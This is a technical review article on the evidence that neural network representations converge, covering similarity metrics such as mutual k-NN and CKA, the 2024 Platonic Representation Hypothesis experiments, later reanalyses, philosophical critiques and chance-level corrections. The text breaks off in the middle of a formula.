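# Reanalyses of the evidence that neural network representations converge

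## How alignment between two models is measured, and the 2024 result

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind today's language and image models, encode the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when one has learned only from text and another only from pictures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) gathered earlier reports of such convergence, added their own measurements, and argued that the models are heading toward one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows on the wall, and the shadows correspond to the models' training data.

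Several groups have since repeated the measurements with other settings, and they disagree about what converges, or whether anything does. Much of the disagreement stems from how they measure the similarity of two networks.

### Comparing networks through their own similarities

A network processes an input in stages called layers, each with many units ("neurons") that each output a number. When the network processes a photo, the ordered list of numbers from one layer is a vector called the network's representation, or embedding, of the photo at that layer. Inputs with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model in which the vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses".

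This kind of comparison does not work between two networks. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the seventh number in one vector does not correspond to the seventh number in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the available measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, lists other changes that researchers often treat as immaterial, such as rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of vectors, or multiplying every number by the same constant. The two layers may also differ in width, and a vector with 768 entries cannot be subtracted from one with 4,096. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty matching recording channels in a brain to units in a computer model, and *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) treats it as a basic problem of the field.

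Ignoring every difference that an invertible linear map can undo is too lenient a solution to this problem. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a score that does this returns the same value for every full-rank representation whose width equals or exceeds the number of test items. Studies in this literature usually use about a thousand items, and many language models have layers wider than that, so the score would be uninformative for those layers. The paper recommends scores that ignore rotation and overall scale but not arbitrary linear stretching.

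Their way of getting such a score is to make all the comparisons inside each network first. Take $n$ items, and for every pair compute the inner product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up), which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The results fill a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the kernel:

$$K(i,j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the function that turns an input into its vector. Rotating the space or reordering the neurons does not change the table, and the table's size does not depend on the layer's width. The table also determines the distances between items, since the squared distance between $i$ and $j$ is $K(i,i)+K(j,j)-2K(i,j)$. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) uses this identity to derive neighbour-based and kernel-based scores from a single table. Alignment is the degree to which two networks' tables agree. The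 AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described it to Quanta Magazine as "the similarity of similarities".

A vision model cannot take in a caption, and a text-only language model cannot take in a photo, so a comparison across the two needs a bridge. Paired data supply it. Each photo comes with a caption; the photos go into the vision model and the captions into the language model. If $u_i$ is the vector for photo $i$ and $v_i$ the vector for its caption, the two tables are

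$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j)=\langle u_i,u_j\rangle,\qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j)=\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

Row 12 of both tables now refers to the same photo-and-caption pair, so one can check whether the items that resemble number 12 as pictures also resemble it as captions. This comparison doesn't require training anything to translate between the two models. It relies entirely on the pairing, which assumes that a photo and its caption are two views of the same thing.

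### Counting shared neighbours

The score at the centre of the debate is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, or mutual k-NN. For each item, find the $k$ items closest to it in model A and the $k$ closest in model B, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by $k$. Then average over all items:

$$S_{\text{mutual }k\text{-NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A, excluding $i$ itself. The score ranges from 0, when no item has any of the same neighbours in both models, to 1, when every item has exactly the same neighbours in both.

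Suppose there are six captioned photos and $k=2$. Photo 1 shows a spaniel on a beach. Its nearest neighbours among the images are photo 2, a retriever on a beach, and photo 3, an empty beach with the same light. The nearest neighbours of its caption are caption 2 and caption 5, which describes a spaniel asleep on a sofa. The image set {2, 3} and the caption set {2, 5} share one of their two members, so item 1 scores 1/2. If the other five items scored 1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the mutual k-NN score would be the mean of all six values, 3/6 = 0.5.

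The example also shows that the score discards much of the information about distance. The score would not change if photo 3 were closer to photo 1 than photo 2 is, or if the retriever were close to the spaniel in one model and far from it in the other, so long as both stayed among the two nearest. Distances to items outside the neighbour sets don't affect the score either, as long as those items stay outside. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise notes that the formula depends on which items are neighbours, not on how far away they are.

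Huh and colleagues describe their score in two incompatible ways, which could mislead anyone trying to reproduce the numbers. Their formula divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$, but a summary table in their appendix describes the score as "intersection over union". That is a related score, which Klabunde and colleagues list as k-NN Jaccard similarity, and it divides by the number of different items in the two sets combined. Item 1 above would then score 1/3, because {2, 3} and {2, 5} share one photo and contain three different photos between them. At low overlaps, the Jaccard version gives roughly half the value.

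### Scores that use all pairs

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for neural networks, compares the two kernels entry by entry. It begins by centering each table, which removes the effect of where the cloud of vectors happens to sit. In matrix form $\bar K=HKH$, where $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, and $\bar L$ is the same thing for the other model's table. Then

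$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^{2}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^{2}}}$$

The numerator multiplies each entry of one table by the matching entry of the other and sums the products, and the denominator divides out the overall size of both tables. The result lies between 0 and 1 for the usual inner-product kernel. One can read it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. Kornblith and colleagues also showed that the numerator equals the sum of the squared inner products, taken over the items, between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. Because the inner products are squared, the few directions along which the vectors vary most affect the score most.

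Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two systems by listing the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each, for instance one minus the correlation of their vectors, and then correlating the two lists. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation for the last step because the distances in two systems should not in general be expected to be proportional. With ranks, RSA compares the order of all the pairs, from most alike to least alike, and ignores the sizes of the distances.

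Far pairs greatly outnumber near ones. A set of 1,024 items contains 523,776 pairs. With $k=10$, at most 10,240 of these, about 2 percent, join an item to one of its 10 nearest neighbours in a given model. RSA and CKA use every pair, so the far pairs can strongly affect their scores, while mutual k-NN uses only the near pairs.

CKNNA, short for centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, sits in between. Huh and colleagues built it by keeping the CKA sum but counting a pair $(i,j)$ only if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models. Write $\alpha(i,j)=1$ for such pairs and 0 for all others. Then

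$$\mathrm{CKNNA}(K,L)=\frac{A(K,L)}{\sqrt{A(K,K)\,A(L,L)}},\qquad A(K,L)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$$

As $k$ grows to include the whole set, CKNNA becomes CKA. Replacing every product $\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}$ in the numerator with 1 treats all near neighbours as equally near, and makes the sum $n\cdot k$ times the mutual k-NN score. CKNNA therefore lies between the 2024 paper's preferred measure, mutual k-NN, and the older global measure, CKA.

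The denominator can be read in more than one way. Read literally, the 2024 definition computes $A(K,K)$ over all the neighbours in one model. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on a different subject that borrows the measure, uses only the shared pairs in all three sums. Under this second reading, two models with very few neighbours in common can still score high if they agree on those few.

| Score | What it compares | What it ignores |
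|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | The identities of each item's k nearest neighbours | All distances, the order among the neighbours, everything farther away |
| CKA | All entries of the two centered kernels | Rotation, neuron order, position and overall scale of the vectors |
| RSA with ranks | The order of all pairwise distances | The sizes of the distances |
| CKNNA | Kernel entries for near neighbours | The kernel values of all pairs that are not neighbours in both models |

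### The 2024 test on images and captions

For their main experiment Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The set has since become the standard test bed of this literature under the name WIT-1024. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, in several sizes, eleven models in all by the count of Quanta Magazine. On the vision side stood five families of vision transformers, a common type of image network that cuts a picture into patches:

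- classifiers trained on the labelled photo collection ImageNet-21K;
- MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image;
- DINOv2, which learns from images without labels;
- CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions;
- CLIP after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

A transformer produces a separate vector for every image patch or word fragment ("token") at every layer, so the team had to choose what would represent a whole image or caption. For the vision models, they used the class token, an extra token that summarizes the image. For the language models, they averaged over all tokens of the caption. The last token alone, the obvious alternative for a model that reads left to right, "did not show any strong alignment signal". Wrapping the caption in a prompt that asked for a description of the image, and then taking the last token, gave similar trends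 to averaging but slightly lower scores.

They cut off entries above the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to have a few neurons with extreme values that would otherwise dominate the distances. They then scaled the vectors to unit length and computed mutual k-NN with $k=10$. Since nobody knew beforehand at which depth a vision model and a language model might agree, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, along with a version that joined features, and reported the highest score. For a vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32, that means picking the best of 384 layer pairs.

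The horizontal axis shows how well each language model predicts text, measured in bits-per-byte over 4 million tokens of web text. Bits-per-byte is the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, so the plot uses one minus that number.

Alignment rose roughly linearly with language-modelling skill. This held for the different kinds of vision model, and better vision models also tended to align better with the language models. CLIP scored higher than the others, as expected of a model trained with captions, but lost part of that lead after further training on ImageNet. The highest scores reached 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, whereas unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the structure unexplained.

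The trend line for each vision model is based on only eleven language models from three families, one of which (OpenLLaMA) is an open reproduction of another. The rise is regular enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But within a family, the better models are generally also larger, so the plot cannot separate the effect of performance from that of size.

The team also added newer language models, including LLaMA 3, Gemma, OLMo and Mixtral, and compared each model's alignment with DINOv2 to its scores on two benchmarks. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low for the weakly aligned models and rose steeply among the most aligned. On another dataset, the team tested captions of different lengths for the same pictures and found that longer, more detailed captions gave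 higher alignment.

### Seventy-eight vision models

For the companion result, which involves only one modality, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, again with $k=10$. Both models in a pair received the same images, so the test needed no captions. The researchers measured competence on the 19 classification tasks in the VTAB benchmark, and counted a task as solved when a model reached at least 80 percent of the best result any of the 78 achieved on it. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and averaged the alignment within each group.

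Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. The team adapted Tolstoy's line about happy families to describe this pattern, writing that "all strong models are alike".

Of the 78 models, 17 were vision transformers of various sizes. Another 60 were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained with contrastive methods (which teach a network to give two versions of one image similar vectors), most of them on small or artificial image collections from earlier studies. The last was a ResNet with random weights. Two networks trained on different kinds of synthetic texture would be expected to differ, and both would do badly on VTAB. Some of the spread among the weak models therefore probably reflects their training data, so the result is less clean evidence of a tendency toward a common representation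 than the summary sentence suggests.

### What the same team found with other metrics

Huh and colleagues tried CKA before mutual k-NN. They report in an appendix that CKA showed "a very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same modality, and note that Bansal and colleagues had similar trouble with it in 2021. They changed measures because they considered CKA too strict. It requires two models to agree on how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and the exact distance between such things may not matter much.

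That argument is sensible, but it narrows the finding. If far pairs do not count, the 2024 data show growing agreement about near neighbours, which is a weaker claim than growing agreement about the whole arrangement. It is also awkward that the team settled on mutual k-NN after another measure had shown little sign of the trend. The trend could still be real, but finding it with mutual k-NN does not by itself show that it is general.

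*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used CKNNA to plot the trend in alignment at different values of $k$, from nearly the whole set of 1,024 down to small neighbourhoods. At high $k$ the results were inconclusive and changed with the type of vision model. As $k$ fell, a consistent rise appeared across models and training tasks. However, each curve is measured from the smallest model's score and divided by the standard deviation, so the plot shows how steady the rise is at each $k$ but not how large it is.

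The appendix also compares mutual k-NN with seven alternatives. These are CKA, a version of CKA corrected for small samples, CKNNA, an older method called SVCCA that correlates the main directions of two representations, and three more neighbour-based scores. Among the 78 vision models, most of these measures ranked the models' similarities in much the same way, with p-values below $10^{-104}$ throughout. These p-values are weak evidence of close agreement, because 78 models form 3,003 pairs, and with that many pairs a rank correlation of about 0.4 would already produce them. The measures agreed less when vision models were compared with language models, and the team wrote that the outcome depended on both the metric and the tasks used to train the vision models.

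### The choices that later work questioned

Each setting of the 2024 protocol had a reason behind it, and most have since come under dispute:

- **Neighbour identities only.** *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates agreement on who is near whom from agreement on the distances.
- **Raw scores.** Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that the 2024 scores come without a baseline for unrelated models, and that for some metrics this baseline rises with the width of the layers.
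- **The best layer pair.** Gröger and colleagues add that the highest of many scores tends to be higher when there are more layers to search.
- **Ten neighbours among 1,024 items.** Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this setting picks up only coarse likeness.
- **One caption per picture.** Koepke and colleagues also question the one-to-one pairing, since a real image has many valid descriptions.
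- **One dataset.** Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago, speaking to Quanta Magazine, doubted that a result from a single set of inputs would carry over to a stranger one.
- **The models of early 2024.** Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer language models stay on the line.

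## What each side says converges

Under the 2024 settings, every group finds that mutual k-NN between vision and language models rises with the size or capability of the language model. The groups disagree about which claim this rise supports. Some of the claims contradict one another, and others differ only in strength. A few critics think the original claim is too loosely worded to be true or false.

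### The case for a single endpoint

Huh and colleagues start from the premise that images and text are both projections of one source, the events in the world. Cameras record some of these events as images, and people describe some of them in sentences. They conclude that a network that models either kind of data well has to learn the statistics of that source.

The team gives three reasons to expect neural networks to develop similar representations as they become larger and more general. First, every additional task or training example rules out some representations that would otherwise have worked, so few remain for a very general model. Second, if a training objective has one best representation, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small ones may settle on different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data, and the team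 conjectures that this tendency grows with size.

These reasons would explain why good models end up alike, but they do not say what the shared representation represents. For that, Huh and colleagues work through an idealised world made of discrete events, in which each event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A contrastive learner in this world receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, its best solution satisfies

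$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within the same time window, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. It is zero for two observations that co-occur exactly as often as chance would have it, and $\log 4$ for two that co-occur four times as often. Because events, images and sentences correspond one to one, images $a$ and $b$ co-occur exactly as often as sentences $a$ and $b$. A learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only sentences therefore arrive at the same kernel, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the squared distances, so the two learners agree on every distance.

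As a check on real data, the team mapped colours by how often they occur together in images and compared this map with language models' representations of colour. Both roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

Real captions leave out details, and no photograph can convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which alignment rises only up to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and the capacity of each model. They also exempt special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts. Their derivation covers models trained by contrastive learning, but the language models in the 2024 experiment were trained to predict the next token.

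On this view, the low scores of 2024 come early in a rising trend. Alignment should keep increasing as models improve, and more informative captions should raise the cap. Training on images should also help language models, and training on text should help vision models. The strongest evidence against this view would be a plateau in which strong general models, given inputs with much the same content, stopped gaining alignment well below the level that two models of the same modality reach. Such evidence is hard to establish because, until someone measures how much information a photo and its caption share, a defender can attribute any plateau to the captions.

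### Neighbours and links without distances

Gröger and colleagues keep the original hypothesis almost word for word but change its ending to say that networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. When they correct the scores for similarity expected by chance, which they call null calibration, the rise in scores that compare the whole arrangement largely disappears. The rise in shared neighbours remains, but the distances to those neighbours do not converge. They conclude that researchers should claim convergence only for "who is near whom". They call their version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because Aristotle, Plato's student, discussed relations in his *Categories*.

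*From Plato to Aristotle* gives a plausible mechanism for such a pattern. It proves that, in an idealised setting, two learners with different contrastive objectives recover the same underlying relation but stretch it differently. A squared distance $D$ in one becomes $2(1-e^{-D/(2t)})$ in the other, where $t$ is a constant called the temperature. With $t=1/2$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order of the distances never changes, so the learners share all their neighbours, yet their CKA stays below 1 however much data they get. The prediction failed when the team trained ordinary image networks, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because the two kinds of learner also disagreed about neighbours.

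If Gröger and colleagues are right that only local structure converges, stronger models should keep gaining shared neighbours while properly corrected global scores stay flat. A corrected global score that rose with capability would count against their claim.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* challenges that restriction on logical grounds. Switching from mutual k-NN to CKA or RSA changes both the scale of the measurement and its reliance on distances, so the comparison cannot show which change made the trend disappear. Neither side of the comparison tests for large-scale structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. A metro map has this kind of structure, since it covers a whole city and shows correctly which stations adjoin, but distorts the distances between them.

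The paper therefore separates relational structure (which items are linked) from metric geometry (how long the links are), and tests each locally and globally. Its global relational measure compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. It concludes that links converge at both scales, while lengths converge much less at either. This predicts that the capability trend will be flatter for measures that require closer agreement on lengths. The claim that links converge globally would lose its support if spanning trees only repeated what nearest neighbours already show. The paper also acknowledges that a spanning tree captures only one form of global structure, and that other forms may behave differently.

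### Agreement on categories, disagreement on detail

Koepke and colleagues ask how fine-grained the agreement between models is. For a photo of a car in a set of a thousand assorted items, the nearest photo and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption naming the same car model. Both matches are sensible, but they are different items. Agreement in the small set may therefore show only that both models group cars together.

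Koepke and colleagues point out that in a dense set, two vision models still agree with each other, and so do two language models. Each modality therefore has a stable order of its own, so the disagreement between them is not just noise in the fine distinctions. Captions that lack detail don't fully explain it either, because more detailed ones improve agreement only up to a point. They conclude that the two modalities share broad categories but arrange the detail differently.

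They describe the result as overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the perceptual worlds of different species. A tick perceives thermal gradients, for example, and a bat perceives echoes. They also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perception depends on what an organism can do, and Eleanor Rosch, who replaced ideal categories with clusters around prototypes. The analogy is loose because ticks and bats differ in their senses and needs, whereas vision models and language models both learn from records that people made.

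This account would be wrong if stronger models began to agree on fine detail across modalities nearly as much as they do within one modality. Koepke and colleagues suggest another test, converting images into text of, say, under a thousand words and then reconstructing the images from the text. If nothing were lost, the one-to-one correspondence in the 2024 derivation would be less of an idealisation than it looks.

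### Ordering the criteria by strength

The fifth reading, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, concerns the tests themselves. It defines an alignment criterion as a test that compares one kind of relation among a shared set of items, such as their neighbour sets, and accepts a pair of models if the relations agree within a tolerance. The layers, the preprocessing, the neighbour count and the number of items are all part of the criterion. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of model pairs that criterion $Q$ accepts. Then $Q_2$ is stronger than $Q_1$ if

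$$\mathcal{A}_{Q_2}\subseteq\mathcal{A}_{Q_1}$$

that is, if every pair that passes $Q_2$ also passes $Q_1$. Some criteria are not comparable in this way. But any two have a weakest criterion stronger than both (pass the two tests) and a strongest criterion weaker than both (pass at least one), and an ordering with this property is a lattice. For exact agreement, its main levels are these:

| What two models share | Where it appears in the debate |
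|---|---|
| All distances | The idealised endpoint of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, up to one scale factor | CKA |
| The order of all pairwise distances | RSA with ranks |
| Each item's $k$ nearest neighbours | Mutual k-NN; the claim of Gröger and colleagues |
| The links of the spanning tree | The global claim of *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* |

Each of the top three levels implies everything below it. The last two are on separate branches, and neither implies the other. One proof in the paper uses four items. Three are at (0,0), (0,1) and (2,1), and the fourth is at (2.1,0). The shortest network joins the left pair to the right pair along the top, where the gap is 2. If the fourth item moves to (1.9,0), every item still ranks the other three in the same order, so all neighbour sets are unchanged, but the shortest network now crosses along the bottom.

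The 2024 claim is therefore at the top of the lattice, while its main evidence comes from near the bottom. That evidence cannot establish the claim, but it does not refute it. The paper also argues that global scores may show no trend because of how Gröger and colleagues combined calibration with layer search, which would leave global convergence an open question.

Real models are far from exact agreement, and once tests allow tolerances, a high score on a "stronger" measure doesn't guarantee a high score on a weaker one. A pair may pass a loose test on distances but fail a strict test on neighbours because of a single near tie. Two unrelated but very wide representations can even pass a strict CKA test while sharing no more neighbours than expected by chance.

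Agreement on the order of distances can also imply near agreement on the distances themselves, up to scale. Earlier theorems show this for dense samples in a fixed low dimension, but learned representations usually have too many dimensions for the theorems to apply.

The ordering has been proved, so no experiment will overturn it. Further experiments could test the explanation that the studies conflict because they used different criteria. That explanation would be wrong if the conflict persisted when everyone applied the same criterion to the same models.

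### Which readings exclude one another

Two models with identical distances also share every neighbour, every spanning-tree link and every category derived from those distances. If Huh and colleagues are right about the endpoint, everything that the rival accounts describe as converging will match there too. The accounts disagree about what does not converge, which is distances in one rival account and fine detail in another. Those are findings about existing models, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is about a limit, so they can both be true as long as alignment keeps rising. Whether alignment is still rising in the newest models therefore matters more to the Platonic hypothesis than how high any one score is.

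Gröger and colleagues and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* both find that neighbours converge and that distances converge only weakly. They disagree on whether any global structure converges.

The dispute between Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues depends on what "local" means, because the Aristotelian hypothesis does not specify a neighbourhood size. If "local" means the ten nearest of about a thousand items, Koepke and colleagues accept the finding but call it coarse. In their view, the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished both reflect the same overlap in categories. If "local" means the nearest items in a set of any density, they reject the hypothesis.

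Representations could share both categories and spanning trees on the original 1,024 items. But a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so if Koepke and colleagues are right, tree agreement should also weaken in denser sets. The lattice reading is compatible with any of these outcomes.

### When two representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that the Platonic claim is incomplete. To say that two models have converged on one representation, one must first say which differences between representations do not matter. Mathematically, this means choosing a group $G$ of transformations and counting $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as the same if some $g$ in $G$ turns one into the other. Yao and colleagues consider three nested choices:

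- Affine maps allow any invertible linear stretching, plus a shift.
- Similarities allow rotation, reflection, shifts and one overall change of scale.
- Isometries allow the same changes except the change of scale.

Whether representations converge depends on which transformations are allowed when comparing them. If any linear stretching is allowed, the proof by Kornblith and colleagues makes convergence nearly trivial for wide layers. If only isometries are allowed, models that differ in width, tokenizer and objective would have to agree on absolute distances, which Yao and colleagues think they generally cannot do. The usual scores are close to an option between these two, but only because of how their formulas work. Two models may also match on one set of inputs and differ on another, so a claim of convergence needs to specify the inputs too.

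The objection applies more to the empirical claim than to the derivation. In the idealised world, Huh and colleagues specify that the kernel agrees up to a constant, which amounts to the strict, isometric reading. Their experiments use a much looser standard, because neighbour sets stay the same even under nonlinear distortions that keep the order of distances, and none of the three groups contains such distortions. The later readings partly answer the objection by each specifying more closely what must match.

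*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on the "Platonic object" to which the representations converge.

### From shared relations to one reality

Suppose the alignment were complete. Several philosophical critics deny that this would show models to be recovering reality.

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the measurements and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic framing. The 2024 derivation ends in a table of co-occurrence statistics and doesn't require an ideal object behind it. The paper draws instead on Wittgenstein's later work to argue that categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance, and that images and words go together because people use them together under physical constraints. Human practice changes, so the target of convergence would change with it. Huh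 and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote suggesting that the distribution of observations could itself be the Platonic reality. On that version, the two sides differ mostly on whether the target is fixed.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate a modest reading of the hypothesis from a strong one. On the modest reading, models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. On the strong reading, models increasingly recover the structure of reality. Landau and Keren find the strong reading in the 2024 paper's comparison with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on truth.

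Their argument against the strong reading starts from Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. An internal state might respond to dogs, and sometimes to a horse in poor light. Correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents either dogs or badly lit horses and is always right. Comparing kernels does not help, because two models that make the same mistakes would align perfectly.

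Some answers tie a state's content to its function, meaning what the state does for the system that uses it. Classical versions derive function from evolution, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning to supply it, so his account could apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what later parts of a network do with a representation. They also treat the chance similarities found by Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of Fodor's problem. That comparison is strained, because chance similarity is a correctable fault in a score, while Fodor's problem would remain even if the alignment were perfect and correctly measured.

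Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept more convergence than most of the critics do. They believe that text, images, sound and brain recordings share a robust relational structure, but they reject the inference that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the embedding algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the environments in which people live on Earth. It is hard to distinguish these explanations from the Platonic one using images and captions, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about it. Huh and colleagues themselves raise the related worry that researchers often aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, which could push models toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

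None of these objections conflicts with the modest, statistical reading, and more alignment data of the same kind would not answer them.

### The empirical questions

The readings part on questions that experiments can address:

- Do global scores still rise with model size after a correction for chance, and does the answer depend on how one chooses the layers?
- Do models that share neighbours also agree on distances, or at least on their order?
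- Does agreement between spanning trees add anything to agreement between nearest neighbours?
- Does agreement across modalities survive when each neighbourhood covers a much smaller share of the items?
- How far do scores across modalities fall below scores within one modality, and how much of the gap do better captions close?
- Do the newest language models continue to gain alignment with vision models, or has the rise stopped?
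- Do the same patterns appear with other images and texts, and in data other than captioned pictures?

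## Scores that arise by chance, and what is left after correcting for them

Two models with nothing in common still get more than zero on most similarity scores. For some scores, this chance level grows with the size of the models, and Gröger and colleagues attribute much of the rise in global scores such as CKA to it.

### Chance overlap between neighbour lists

Suppose someone shuffles the captions of WIT-1024, so that each photo gets a random caption. Photo 1 still has its ten nearest photos among the other 1,023. The ten nearest captions are now a random draw of ten from the same 1,023 items, so each of the ten photos has a 10 in 1,023 chance of turning up among them. On average the two lists share 10 × 10/1,023 items, or about 0.098 of an item. Dividing by $k$ gives the chance score:

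$$\mathbb{E}[S_{\text{mutual }k\text{-NN}}]=\frac{1}{k}\cdot k\cdot\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{k}{n-1}=\frac{10}{1023}\approx 0.0098$$

This formula does not depend on layer width, so a larger model has no advantage. Chance scores also vary little. Gröger and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.31 for the number of shared neighbours for a single item. If the items were independent, the average over all 1,024 would typically differ from 0.0098 by only about 0.001. The best score of 2024, 0.16, is sixteen times the chance level, and chance cannot plausibly explain it.

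### Chance similarity in CKA

CKA has a much higher chance level. To see why, take two layers of pure noise, each with $n$ items and $d$ neurons, in which every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. After centering, write them as tables $X$ and $Y$ with a row per item and a column per neuron. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

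where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of all squared entries.

The numerator sums the squared inner products of all $d^2$ pairs of neurons, with one neuron from each layer. Even when the neurons are unrelated, each square averages $n-1$ over a finite set of items, so the numerator averages $d^2(n-1)$.

In the denominator, each layer meets itself. The $d(d-1)$ pairs of different neurons again contribute $n-1$ each, and the $d$ pairs of a neuron with itself contribute $(n-1)(n+1)$ each. The sum is $d(n-1)(n+d)$, and since both layers have the same width, the whole denominator is about that large. Therefore

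$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2(n-1)}{d(n-1)(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 items, the formula gives about 0.43 for layers with 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers with 4,096. The project page of Gröger and colleagues uses $n-1$ instead of $n$, which makes no noticeable difference here.

If the two layers differ in width, the chance level is roughly the geometric mean of the chance levels for each width. A vision layer with 768 neurons would score about 0.53 against an unrelated language layer with 2,048 neurons, and 0.59 against one with 4,096. Raw CKA would therefore rise with model size even if the representations were unrelated.

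The inflation comes from the diagonals of the kernel tables. In a wide layer of noise, an item's inner product with itself is far larger than its inner product with any other item, so the diagonal dominates both models' tables and makes them look alike. This also happens when the models are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for representations that combine a fixed amount of shared signal with noise, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of items stays the same, however weak the shared signal is.

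One remedy, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centering to match. It uses an estimator that statisticians had worked out years earlier and that Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random table of 1,024 items and 1,024 features with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

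Murphy and colleagues also compared two image networks with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. With magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, ordinary CKA gave the same score whether or not they had shuffled the order of the recordings. The score therefore did not reflect how the brain had responded to particular pictures. Debiased CKA gave zero in both cases. With functional MRI, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the correct order.

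### Why real layers have a lower chance level

The values of 0.43 and 0.80 assume that the vectors spread equally in all directions. Activations in trained networks vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a layer with thousands of neurons behaves like a much narrower one. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles of the pairing:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

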